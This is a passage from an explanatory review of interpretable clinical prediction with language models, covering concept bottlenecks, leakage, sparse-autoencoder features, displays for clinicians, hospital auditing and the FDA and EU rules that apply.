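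*Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes SNOW, a system in which language models propose features, extract them from clinical notes and check samples of the results. A logistic regression then uses these features and structured data, such as age and blood tests, to predict whether prostate cancer will recur within five years of treatment.

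| Information used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.691 |
| Structured data and features that clinicians extracted by hand | 0.771 |
| Structured data and the clinicians' features, extracted by a language model | 0.732 |
| Structured data and SNOW's features | 0.761 |

The researchers also tried 14 automatic ways of turning the notes into numbers, including word counts and learned representations. None improved on the structured data alone.

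Only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, though, so each model was trained on about seven recurrences and tested on about four. With so few, a short list of relevant features has a great advantage over a long representation. The researchers repeated the test 50 times, but always with the same 147 patients, so the repetitions can't show whether the result would hold for other patients. Wang and colleagues expect representations to do better with more data.

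In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training cases. They used EHRSHOT, a collection of 15 prediction tasks based on coded hospital records. For each task, a language model read up to 40 example records and wrote a rubric listing the information to extract from each patient's record. The rubric for low blood sodium, for instance, includes the last three sodium results and any medicines that can lower sodium.

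With all the training data, the rubrics reached an average AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.772 for individual summaries written by a language model and 0.725 for a clinical model pretrained on 2.57 million patients' records. With only ten positive and ten negative training cases per task, the summaries had a larger lead over the clinical model, at 0.701 to 0.597. The language model's general medical knowledge seems to help most when there are few training cases.

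These results show that organising a record helps, but they don't measure the effect of a bottleneck, because in both versions software turned the finished text back into a hidden representation before making the prediction. Only one other version predicted from named features, usually 200 to 250 per task. It did much worse with ten cases of each kind (0.616), but nearly caught up when it had all the data.

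Accuracy also depended on how well the features covered the target. The version with named features predicted laboratory results best, and these depend heavily on a few recent measurements that a rubric can list. For intensive care transfers, long stays and readmissions, the clinical model did better, scoring 0.818 compared with 0.786 for the standard rubrics. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the clinical model had learned about such events from its much larger collection of records.

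*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* restricts the second stage much further. Its system, AgentScore, builds checklists in which every rule is worth one point. A language model proposes the rules, and software keeps those that work on patient data. One checklist estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis from FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second:

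- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years.
- FEV₁ is at most 50% of the expected value.
- FEV₁ is at most 30% of the expected value.
- The patient has needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

A score of two or more points means high risk. A patient whose FEV₁ is 25% of the expected value meets both the second and third rules, so this measurement alone is enough to classify the patient as high risk.

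Across eight hospital tasks, the checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for decision trees. The checklist scored lower than the decision tree on the acute kidney injury task (0.79 to 0.85) but slightly higher on the atrial fibrillation task (0.81 to 0.79). When the language model wrote checklists without testing the rules on data, they averaged only 0.59. The loss looks small partly because the comparison models were also fairly simple. A stronger model that could use the full record might outperform the checklists by more.

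### Average accuracy and rare levels

A correct final prediction doesn't show that the scores behind it are correct, so researchers also need to check the scores. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán's bottleneck named the right state for 80.1% of 1,941 facial regions. This is less accurate than always choosing the most common state for each region, which would be right 86.9% of the time but would never find a sign of pain.

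| State | Pain level | Number of regions | Share the model recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 0 | 762 | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 1 | 80 | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 2 | 34 | 32.4% |
| Eye open | 0 | 629 | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 1 | 104 | 58.7% |
| Nose, shallow U | 0 | 296 | 24.3% |
| Nose, shallow V | 1 | 35 | 37.1% |
| Nose, extended V | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Two of the model's failures are hard to see in its average accuracy. It missed about two-thirds of the flipped ears, the most serious ear sign, but these are so rare that the misses hardly affect the average. It also classified only about a quarter of the noses correctly. For ears and eyes alone, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 86% for always naming the most common state. The model is therefore useful for ears and eyes but unreliable for noses.

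A model that scores depression items could likewise miss most patients with suicidal thoughts if such patients are rare. Figures for each level also need to include the number of cases they are based on. The extended V appeared only once in these photographs, so no method could have learned to recognise it from them.

### Leakage

A score can also carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two patients have pneumonia scores of 0.62 and 0.67, and the small difference reflects their ages. The second stage can learn to use that difference, which may improve the prediction, but a clinician would think the model was responding to pneumonia.

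In a check of 12 photographs from the sheep study, the model labelled six of the 11 noses as an extended V, the most severe nose state. All six were relaxed, and the model predicted no pain in each case. It had learned to recognise something that pain-free sheep have in common and attached it to a label with almost no examples. The second stage then treated the extended V as evidence against pain.

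Accuracy on the final prediction doesn't show whether the scores are named correctly. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained the bottleneck without labels for the regions, its kappa was practically unchanged at 0.528, but the share of regions it named correctly fell from 80% to 11%. The prediction still depended entirely on eight scores with clinical names, even though most of those names were wrong.

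Some of a bottleneck's accuracy can also come from leakage. In the standard version, each region's score included information from neighbouring regions, so an "eye" score partly described the ears. Removing this leakage raised the share of correct states to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.524 to 0.446, so a vet who wants each score to describe only its own region would have to accept a less accurate prediction.

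Narain and colleagues measured leakage by comparing each predicted score with the true one:

leakage = share of the uncertainty about the diagnosis that the predicted score removes − share that the true score removes

If a patient's true kidney score removes 10% of the uncertainty and the predicted score removes 18%, the extra 8 percentage points must come from something other than kidney function. No score in the study had a larger excess than this. When the predicted score removes less uncertainty than the true one, the researchers count the difference as zero. They argue that adding scores from the notes reduced leakage, but the evidence is mixed. The total excess for the 14 original scores rose from 0.17 to 0.28, while a separate measure of how much the scores reveal about one another fell. The researchers also point out that the predictions shared more information with the true diagnoses,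 but any more accurate model would show that.

Allowing only 0 or 1 limits leakage, because 0.62 and 0.67 both become 1. Whole-number levels on a clinical scale also limit it, since a score from 1 to 7 can separate patients into at most seven groups. But this rounding can noticeably reduce accuracy. In the study by McInerney and colleagues, replacing probabilities with yes-or-no answers lowered AUROC by 0.023 for readmission and by up to 0.088 for death in hospital. Some of the lost information may have been leakage, but some probably reflected uncertainty about the patient, and the comparison doesn't show how much was due to each.

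Hard scores can also measure something other than what they are named for. In the ARDS study, Llama 3 scored pneumonia as yes or no. Experts found pneumonia in 40% of patients, but the published error rates imply that Llama 3 reported it in about 69%. The pneumonia score was also the most useful of the eight for predicting ARDS. It may have responded to lung problems in general, in which case "pneumonia" is too narrow a name.

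### What a correction can achieve

Correcting a score helps only if the second stage uses that score as its name suggests. Suppose the model labels a pain-free sheep's relaxed nose as an extended V, and a vet corrects it to a shallow U. With the average weights in the sheep study, a complete switch lowers the raw score for "no pain" by 0.88 and raises the one for "moderate pain" by 0.76, so the correction pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

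Narain and colleagues report much better results for ARDS, but they corrected scores only for patients the model had misclassified. They also chose the three scores to change based on which had fixed the most errors. In the bottleneck without notes, inserting the true values fixed 24 of 77 missed cases, while inserting each score's average across the training patients fixed 26. Since every prediction in the test was wrong, any change large enough to reverse the prediction counted as a success.

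For false alarms in the version with notes, the true values clearly mattered, fixing 45 of 55 errors, while the averages fixed 10. But a clinician would not know in advance which predictions were wrong. A fairer test would have clinicians correct every patient's scores without seeing the diagnosis, and would count both the wrong predictions they fix and the right ones they spoil. In the hazard triage study described earlier, changing named scores broke more answers than it fixed.

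## Which approach can clinicians read, check and audit more easily?

A clinician can correct a wrong score only after noticing it, and noticing it depends partly on what the screen shows. The two displays below use made-up scores and features for the patient with depression in the opening example.

### One patient, two displays

The MADRS display gives a score for each symptom and the line of the note that the model cited for it. This extract shows four of the ten symptoms.

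| Symptom | Score (0 to 6) | Line cited from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sadness | 4 | Line 3: "Low almost every day for two months." |
| Lassitude (difficulty getting started) | 3 | Line 5: "Still goes to work, with great effort." |
| Suicidal thoughts | 3 | Line 8: "Has thought about suicide. Wants to live." |
| Reduced sleep | 0 | None |

A psychiatrist can look up line 8, compare it with the scale's written definitions and decide that suicidal thoughts should be rated 4. They can also see that the model cited nothing for sleep, so the 0 is an assumption and someone should ask the patient.

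The probe display shows an estimated CGI-S score. The probe is linear and uses sparse autoencoder features as inputs, so the features' contributions add up exactly to the estimate.

| Internal feature | Proposed name | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 2.5 |
| 2210 | Persistent low mood | +0.7 |
| 517 | Functioning with effort | +0.3 |
| 6044 | Worsening symptoms | +0.2 |
| 3391 | Line breaks in lists | +0.1 |
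| **Estimate** | | **3.8** |

This arithmetic fully explains the probe's 3.8. It also shows that line breaks in the note slightly raised the estimate, which the MADRS display can't show. But the psychiatrist can't tell from feature 6044's name whether it responds to worsening depression, worsening pain or a stock phrase.

| What a clinician can check without the developers | MADRS scores with cited lines | Probe value with named features |
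|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence in the note? | Yes | Only if the display marks the words that activated each feature |
| Does the evidence justify the level? | Yes, using the written definitions | No, because features have no defined levels |
| Does the arithmetic add up? | Yes | Yes, if the display lists every contribution |
| Does each name fit what it describes? | Yes, the scale defines each symptom | Only with many example texts |
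| Did this evidence produce the score? | No | Yes for the probe's estimate, no for the model's own answer |

*Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) sets out requirements for marking school tests that also suit clinical scores. An explanation should match the actual computation, start from things a person can point to in the text, and proceed in defined steps, any of which a person can take over. The two approaches differ most on this last requirement. A psychiatrist can replace the model's score for suicidal thoughts and add up the total again, but nobody can read a note and supply the correct activation of feature 6044.

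### What clinicians prefer to read

Clinicians seem to prefer explanations that group the evidence by symptom. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 943 interview transcripts to build a system that recognises people at high risk of psychosis. The system splits each interview into 15 symptom areas, uses a language model to summarise each area, and passes the summaries to a smaller classifier. The researchers then used SHAP, which estimates how much each word pushed the classifier towards its prediction. They showed the results in seven formats to 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, who rated how interpretable each format was.

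| Format | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with each word coloured by its influence | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentence for a symptom | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas with a written summary | 4.32 |

The top four formats are too close to rank with confidence, but all the symptom-based formats did much better than the two that showed single words. Of the 20 written comments, three were requests for structured symptom tables and one was a request for a severity scale.

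All seven formats start from the same SHAP values, so the ratings measure presentation and provide little evidence about faithfulness. The written summaries may be less faithful than the word charts, because a second language model writes them and adds neighbouring sentences and a quotation from the interview. A clinician can check the quotation, but some of the surrounding details may not have influenced the classifier.

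Splitting interviews by symptom also raised the classifiers' accuracy from about 84% at best to more than 90%. Labelling everyone high-risk would have been right about 84% of the time. For one classifier, splitting and summarising together raised the share of healthy people correctly identified from 40% to 81%, while the share for high-risk people fell from 96% to 93%.

Clinicians also liked the names for sparse autoencoder features in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, but agreed only weakly on which ones were good. Six of the 30 names received a 2 out of 5 from at least one clinician. A common objection was that a name was too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a feature whose measurements couldn't distinguish that condition from other kinds of shock.

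Much of the appeal of named features may come from their names. In the same study, a language model wrote explanations for individual patients, some based on named features and others on the importance of single measurements. Both a language-model judge and a panel of clinicians tended to find the explanations with named features better reasoned and more useful for deciding what to do. When the researchers removed the names, those explanations no longer had a clear advantage. The researchers also warn that a language model can write a fluent clinical explanation from almost any input.

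### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

A high rating doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone notice a mistake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations do help, in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time without AI help. Some then saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

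| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. For the biased model, these areas had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive reader might have noticed the problem. The explanations reduced the harm by only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

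Showing the whole calculation doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

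Neither experiment tested a clinical scale with cited lines. That format gives clinicians a more specific task than a heat map does, because they can check whether each cited line supports the score. A busy clinician may still accept the score without reading the lines.

### Auditing a model that answers on a scale

A display helps with one patient at a time, while an audit measures how often the scores are wrong and for which patients. A hospital can audit a scale-based model using its own notes and staff. Two clinicians should rate each sampled case without seeing the model's score or each other's, which could influence them. A third clinician should settle disagreements, but the hospital should keep both original sets of ratings because agreement between the two clinicians limits how well any model can do.

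The sample must include patients whom the model classifies as healthy. Suppose a model assigns ESI levels to 1,000 patients, and clinicians review all 100 that it rates urgent but only 100 of the other 900.

| Model's level | Patients | Reviewed | Urgent, according to clinicians | Estimated urgent patients in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 to 5 | 900 | 100 | 3 | 27 |

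The model probably missed about 27 urgent patients, because each of the 3 found among the reviewed patients at levels 3 to 5 represents nine. Its sensitivity is therefore closer to 60/87, or 69%, than to the 60/63, or 95%, calculated from the reviewed cases alone. The estimate is uncertain because finding 3 urgent patients among 100 is compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 8.5%, or roughly 6 to 77 missed patients. The hospital should review more of the patients whom the model rated as less urgent.

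The hospital should then make a grid comparing the model's levels with the clinicians' levels for all patients, and another for each important group. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly recommends reporting results separately by age, sex, ethnicity and clinical subtype, but notes that some groups will be too small to analyse. If the model misses 2 of 6 urgent patients in a group, the true miss rate could be from 4% to 78%. If it misses 12 of 60, the range is 11% to 32%.

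Kelly also recommends checking calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match the actual results. Suppose the model gives its chosen level a probability of about 0.9 on 100 notes, and clinicians agree with 70 of those levels. On another 100 notes the probability is about 0.6, and they agree with 55. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is their average, weighted by the number of notes:

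(100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.125

Next, the hospital should submit perhaps 50 notes five times each and count how many don't get the same level every time. It can also reword irrelevant details or change the layout in a few notes to see whether the scores change. Neither test needs new clinical ratings, and both work with a commercial model whose internals the hospital can't see.

Monitoring after deployment requires two sets of notes. The first is a fixed set that the model scores every month. A change in these scores beyond the usual variation between runs suggests that the supplier has altered the model or its settings. The second is a fresh sample that clinicians also rate every few months. If scores on the fixed set are stable but the model and clinicians agree less on the fresh sample, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients, in how staff write notes or in how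 clinicians rate them.

Kelly argues that the hospital and supplier should agree in advance who checks the results and what change will lead to repairs or suspension. Many of these measures have no accepted threshold, so Kelly suggests comparing the model's current performance with its performance when the hospital approved it. For example, a statistically significant rise in calibration error could count as a breach.

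### Auditing a probe

A probe that estimates a clinical score needs the same clinician ratings, grids and fresh samples. It also needs someone who can run the model and save its hidden representations. The audit record should include the exact model version, prompt, layer and token position, because changing any of these can change the estimate.

A probe should give almost exactly the same estimate each time it is run on the same note and prompt, because the model computes the note's hidden representations before it randomly selects any words for its answer. The output probabilities for the first word of an answer have this advantage too.

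Updating the model causes much more work with a probe than with a stated score. The 212th number in the new model's hidden representation has no fixed relationship to the 212th number in the old one, and the new representation may be longer or shorter. The hospital can reuse its rated notes, but someone must run them all through the new model, refit the probe, and repeat the comparisons with shuffled labels and a word-count classifier. With a stated score, the hospital only has to rerun the audit notes and compare the new scores with the existing ratings.

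If the display includes named features, someone also has to retrain the autoencoder and check the names. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* shows why old names may not carry over. The researchers trained the autoencoder several times from different random starting points and matched similar features between versions. They also compared autoencoders trained on different prediction models.

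| | Same model, retrained autoencoder | Different prediction models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched features sharing at least two of their three main measurements | 77% | 78% to 88% | about 1% |
| Agreement on which features matter most (1 is perfect) | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

When the prediction model changed, the features still grouped similar measurements, but their importance to the predictions differed greatly. After an update, a clinician might therefore see familiar feature names without knowing that the model now relies on different features.

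The number of features the autoencoder uses can also change with the patients. When the researchers applied it to patients from later years at the same hospital, 440 of its 1,280 features went unused, compared with 26 in the original data. A sudden rise in unused features could be a warning that the patients or records have changed, and staff could track it without waiting for clinicians' ratings.

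### Finding shortcuts that a score would hide

Internal features can show that a model relies on something irrelevant. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) studied models that use intensive care patients' discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such a model may learn that a template or heading is more common among patients who die. Its risk score would look normal, but it could fail when the hospital changes the template.

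Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders on two medical language models. They then had another language model name each feature and classify it as clinical or an artefact of the document, based on the ten passages that activated it most strongly. They ran this step three times and treated a feature as an artefact only if all three runs agreed. The artefact features responded to line breaks, semicolons, tick-box marks such as "(x) yes", and the placeholders that replace names and dates in research data. These placeholders would not appear in an ordinary hospital note.

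The researchers then removed these features while training the model to predict deaths:

new h = h − (c₁ × d₁ + c₂ × d₂ + …)

Here h is the hidden representation, each c is the activation of an artefact feature, and each d is the autoencoder's direction for that feature. The rest of the representation stays the same. Mu and Chen call this concept-guided fine-tuning.

AUROC rose in all four main comparisons using ClinicalBERT, the smaller of the two models, and the best result was a rise from 0.832 to 0.858. It rose in only one of the four using Clinical-Longformer, which can process longer notes. In a separate test, blocking the same number of features related to mortality made predictions worse, which suggests that the choice of features mattered.

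Deleting the visible formatting from the notes before training gave an AUROC of 0.855 in the setting with the best ClinicalBERT result. This simpler fix worked less well in some other settings, but it suggests that internal features may be most useful for finding a problem. A hospital that already suspects formatting affects the scores can reformat some notes and see whether the scores change, without access to the model's internals.

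Mu and Chen also explain individual predictions by estimating how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. These estimates rank the features almost exactly as removing them one at a time would (correlation 0.98), so the calculation is fairly faithful, but some of the features' names are doubtful.

One feature that raised the risk appears in the main results as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The appendix describes the same feature as worsening or new symptoms, and its example text mentions a high temperature, worsening pain and drainage, none of which is clearly connected with lung disease. A clinician who saw "COPD exacerbation" beside a surgical patient's risk score could waste time looking for a lung problem.

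Another feature that raised the risk responds to a soft abdomen, which is usually a reassuring finding. A feature that lowered the risk has a code for surgical complications, but its example text is just the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure", so some formatting signals may remain. No clinician checked the features' names, and Mu and Chen say experts should review both the names and the removed features before anyone uses the method in a clinic.

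### Two arguments about explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues for using models whose calculations people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would amount to the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. Rudin also disputes that models people can follow must be less accurate, particularly when their inputs already have clear meanings.

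The main difficulty for this argument is that somebody has to extract the meaningful inputs from a clinical note, and a language model that does so is opaque. The system that Kim and colleagues built for school tests has this limitation. A language model marks whether a student's answer contains each statement on a list, and a simple formula adds up a weight for each mark to give the grade. On average, the system's weighted kappa was within 0.06 of the best opaque method's, so it lost little accuracy by using a visible formula. A teacher can correct any mark, but can't see how the language model chose it.

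*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations added after a prediction can't reassure a clinician about an individual patient. A heat map may show that a model used the right part of an X-ray, but not whether it used a relevant feature there, and people tend to assume that it used the one they would have looked for. The paper recommends testing models thoroughly on different groups of patients instead.

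They do accept that explanations can help developers audit a model's overall behaviour. The results from Mu and Chen fit this view well, because the features helped find formatting problems across thousands of notes, but the features' names could mislead a clinician about one patient. Kelly gives explanations a larger role, arguing that clinicians are more willing to engage with a system they can interpret, but agrees that hospitals should decide whether to use it based on test results.

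A bare stated score doesn't meet Rudin's standard, because the calculation behind it is hidden. MADRS item scores meet it only for the final step, where they are added up. The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues applies less to a bare score, because it comes with no explanation that could mislead anyone. The score also suits the testing they recommend, since clinicians can rate the same patients on the same scale. A hospital still has to do that testing, even when the scale is a recognised one.

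### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device, but US law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. FDA can regulate software that fails any of them as a device, but such software isn't banned.

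To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that developers:

- state the intended users and patients
- identify the information the software uses
- describe in plain language how they built and tested it
- show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data

The recommendation should also be based on information the professional can understand. A CGI-S score of "4" with no supporting evidence would fall well short of this. Cited lines, a list of missing information and published test results would come much closer, while a list of features with doubtful names would add little.

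FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One program, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the review condition partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its suggestions. Another ranks treatments for depression and fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify which studies best match the patient. FDA doesn't ask for access to hidden representations. It also doesn't require a test of whether an explanation reflects the software's computation, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be hard to detect under this guidance.

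Some uses of software aren't exempt from device rules, even when the software explains its output well. FDA considers independent review unrealistic for urgent decisions, because professionals have too little time and are more likely to rely on the software. A tool that assigns ESI levels in an emergency department would therefore fail the independent review condition. Software that advises patients directly, such as a chatbot recommending one of the four care tiers, also falls outside the exemption. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates 90-day mortality after a lung transplant to help with planning, provided it uses accepted clinical information and a professional reviews the result.

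The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Developers must provide instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations, and the people overseeing a system must be able to override it and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. These duties don't require giving clinicians access to a model's internal numbers.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that a 2026 amendment moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt.

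US guidance on language models is also incomplete. In August, the FDA asked for public comments on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to publish draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.
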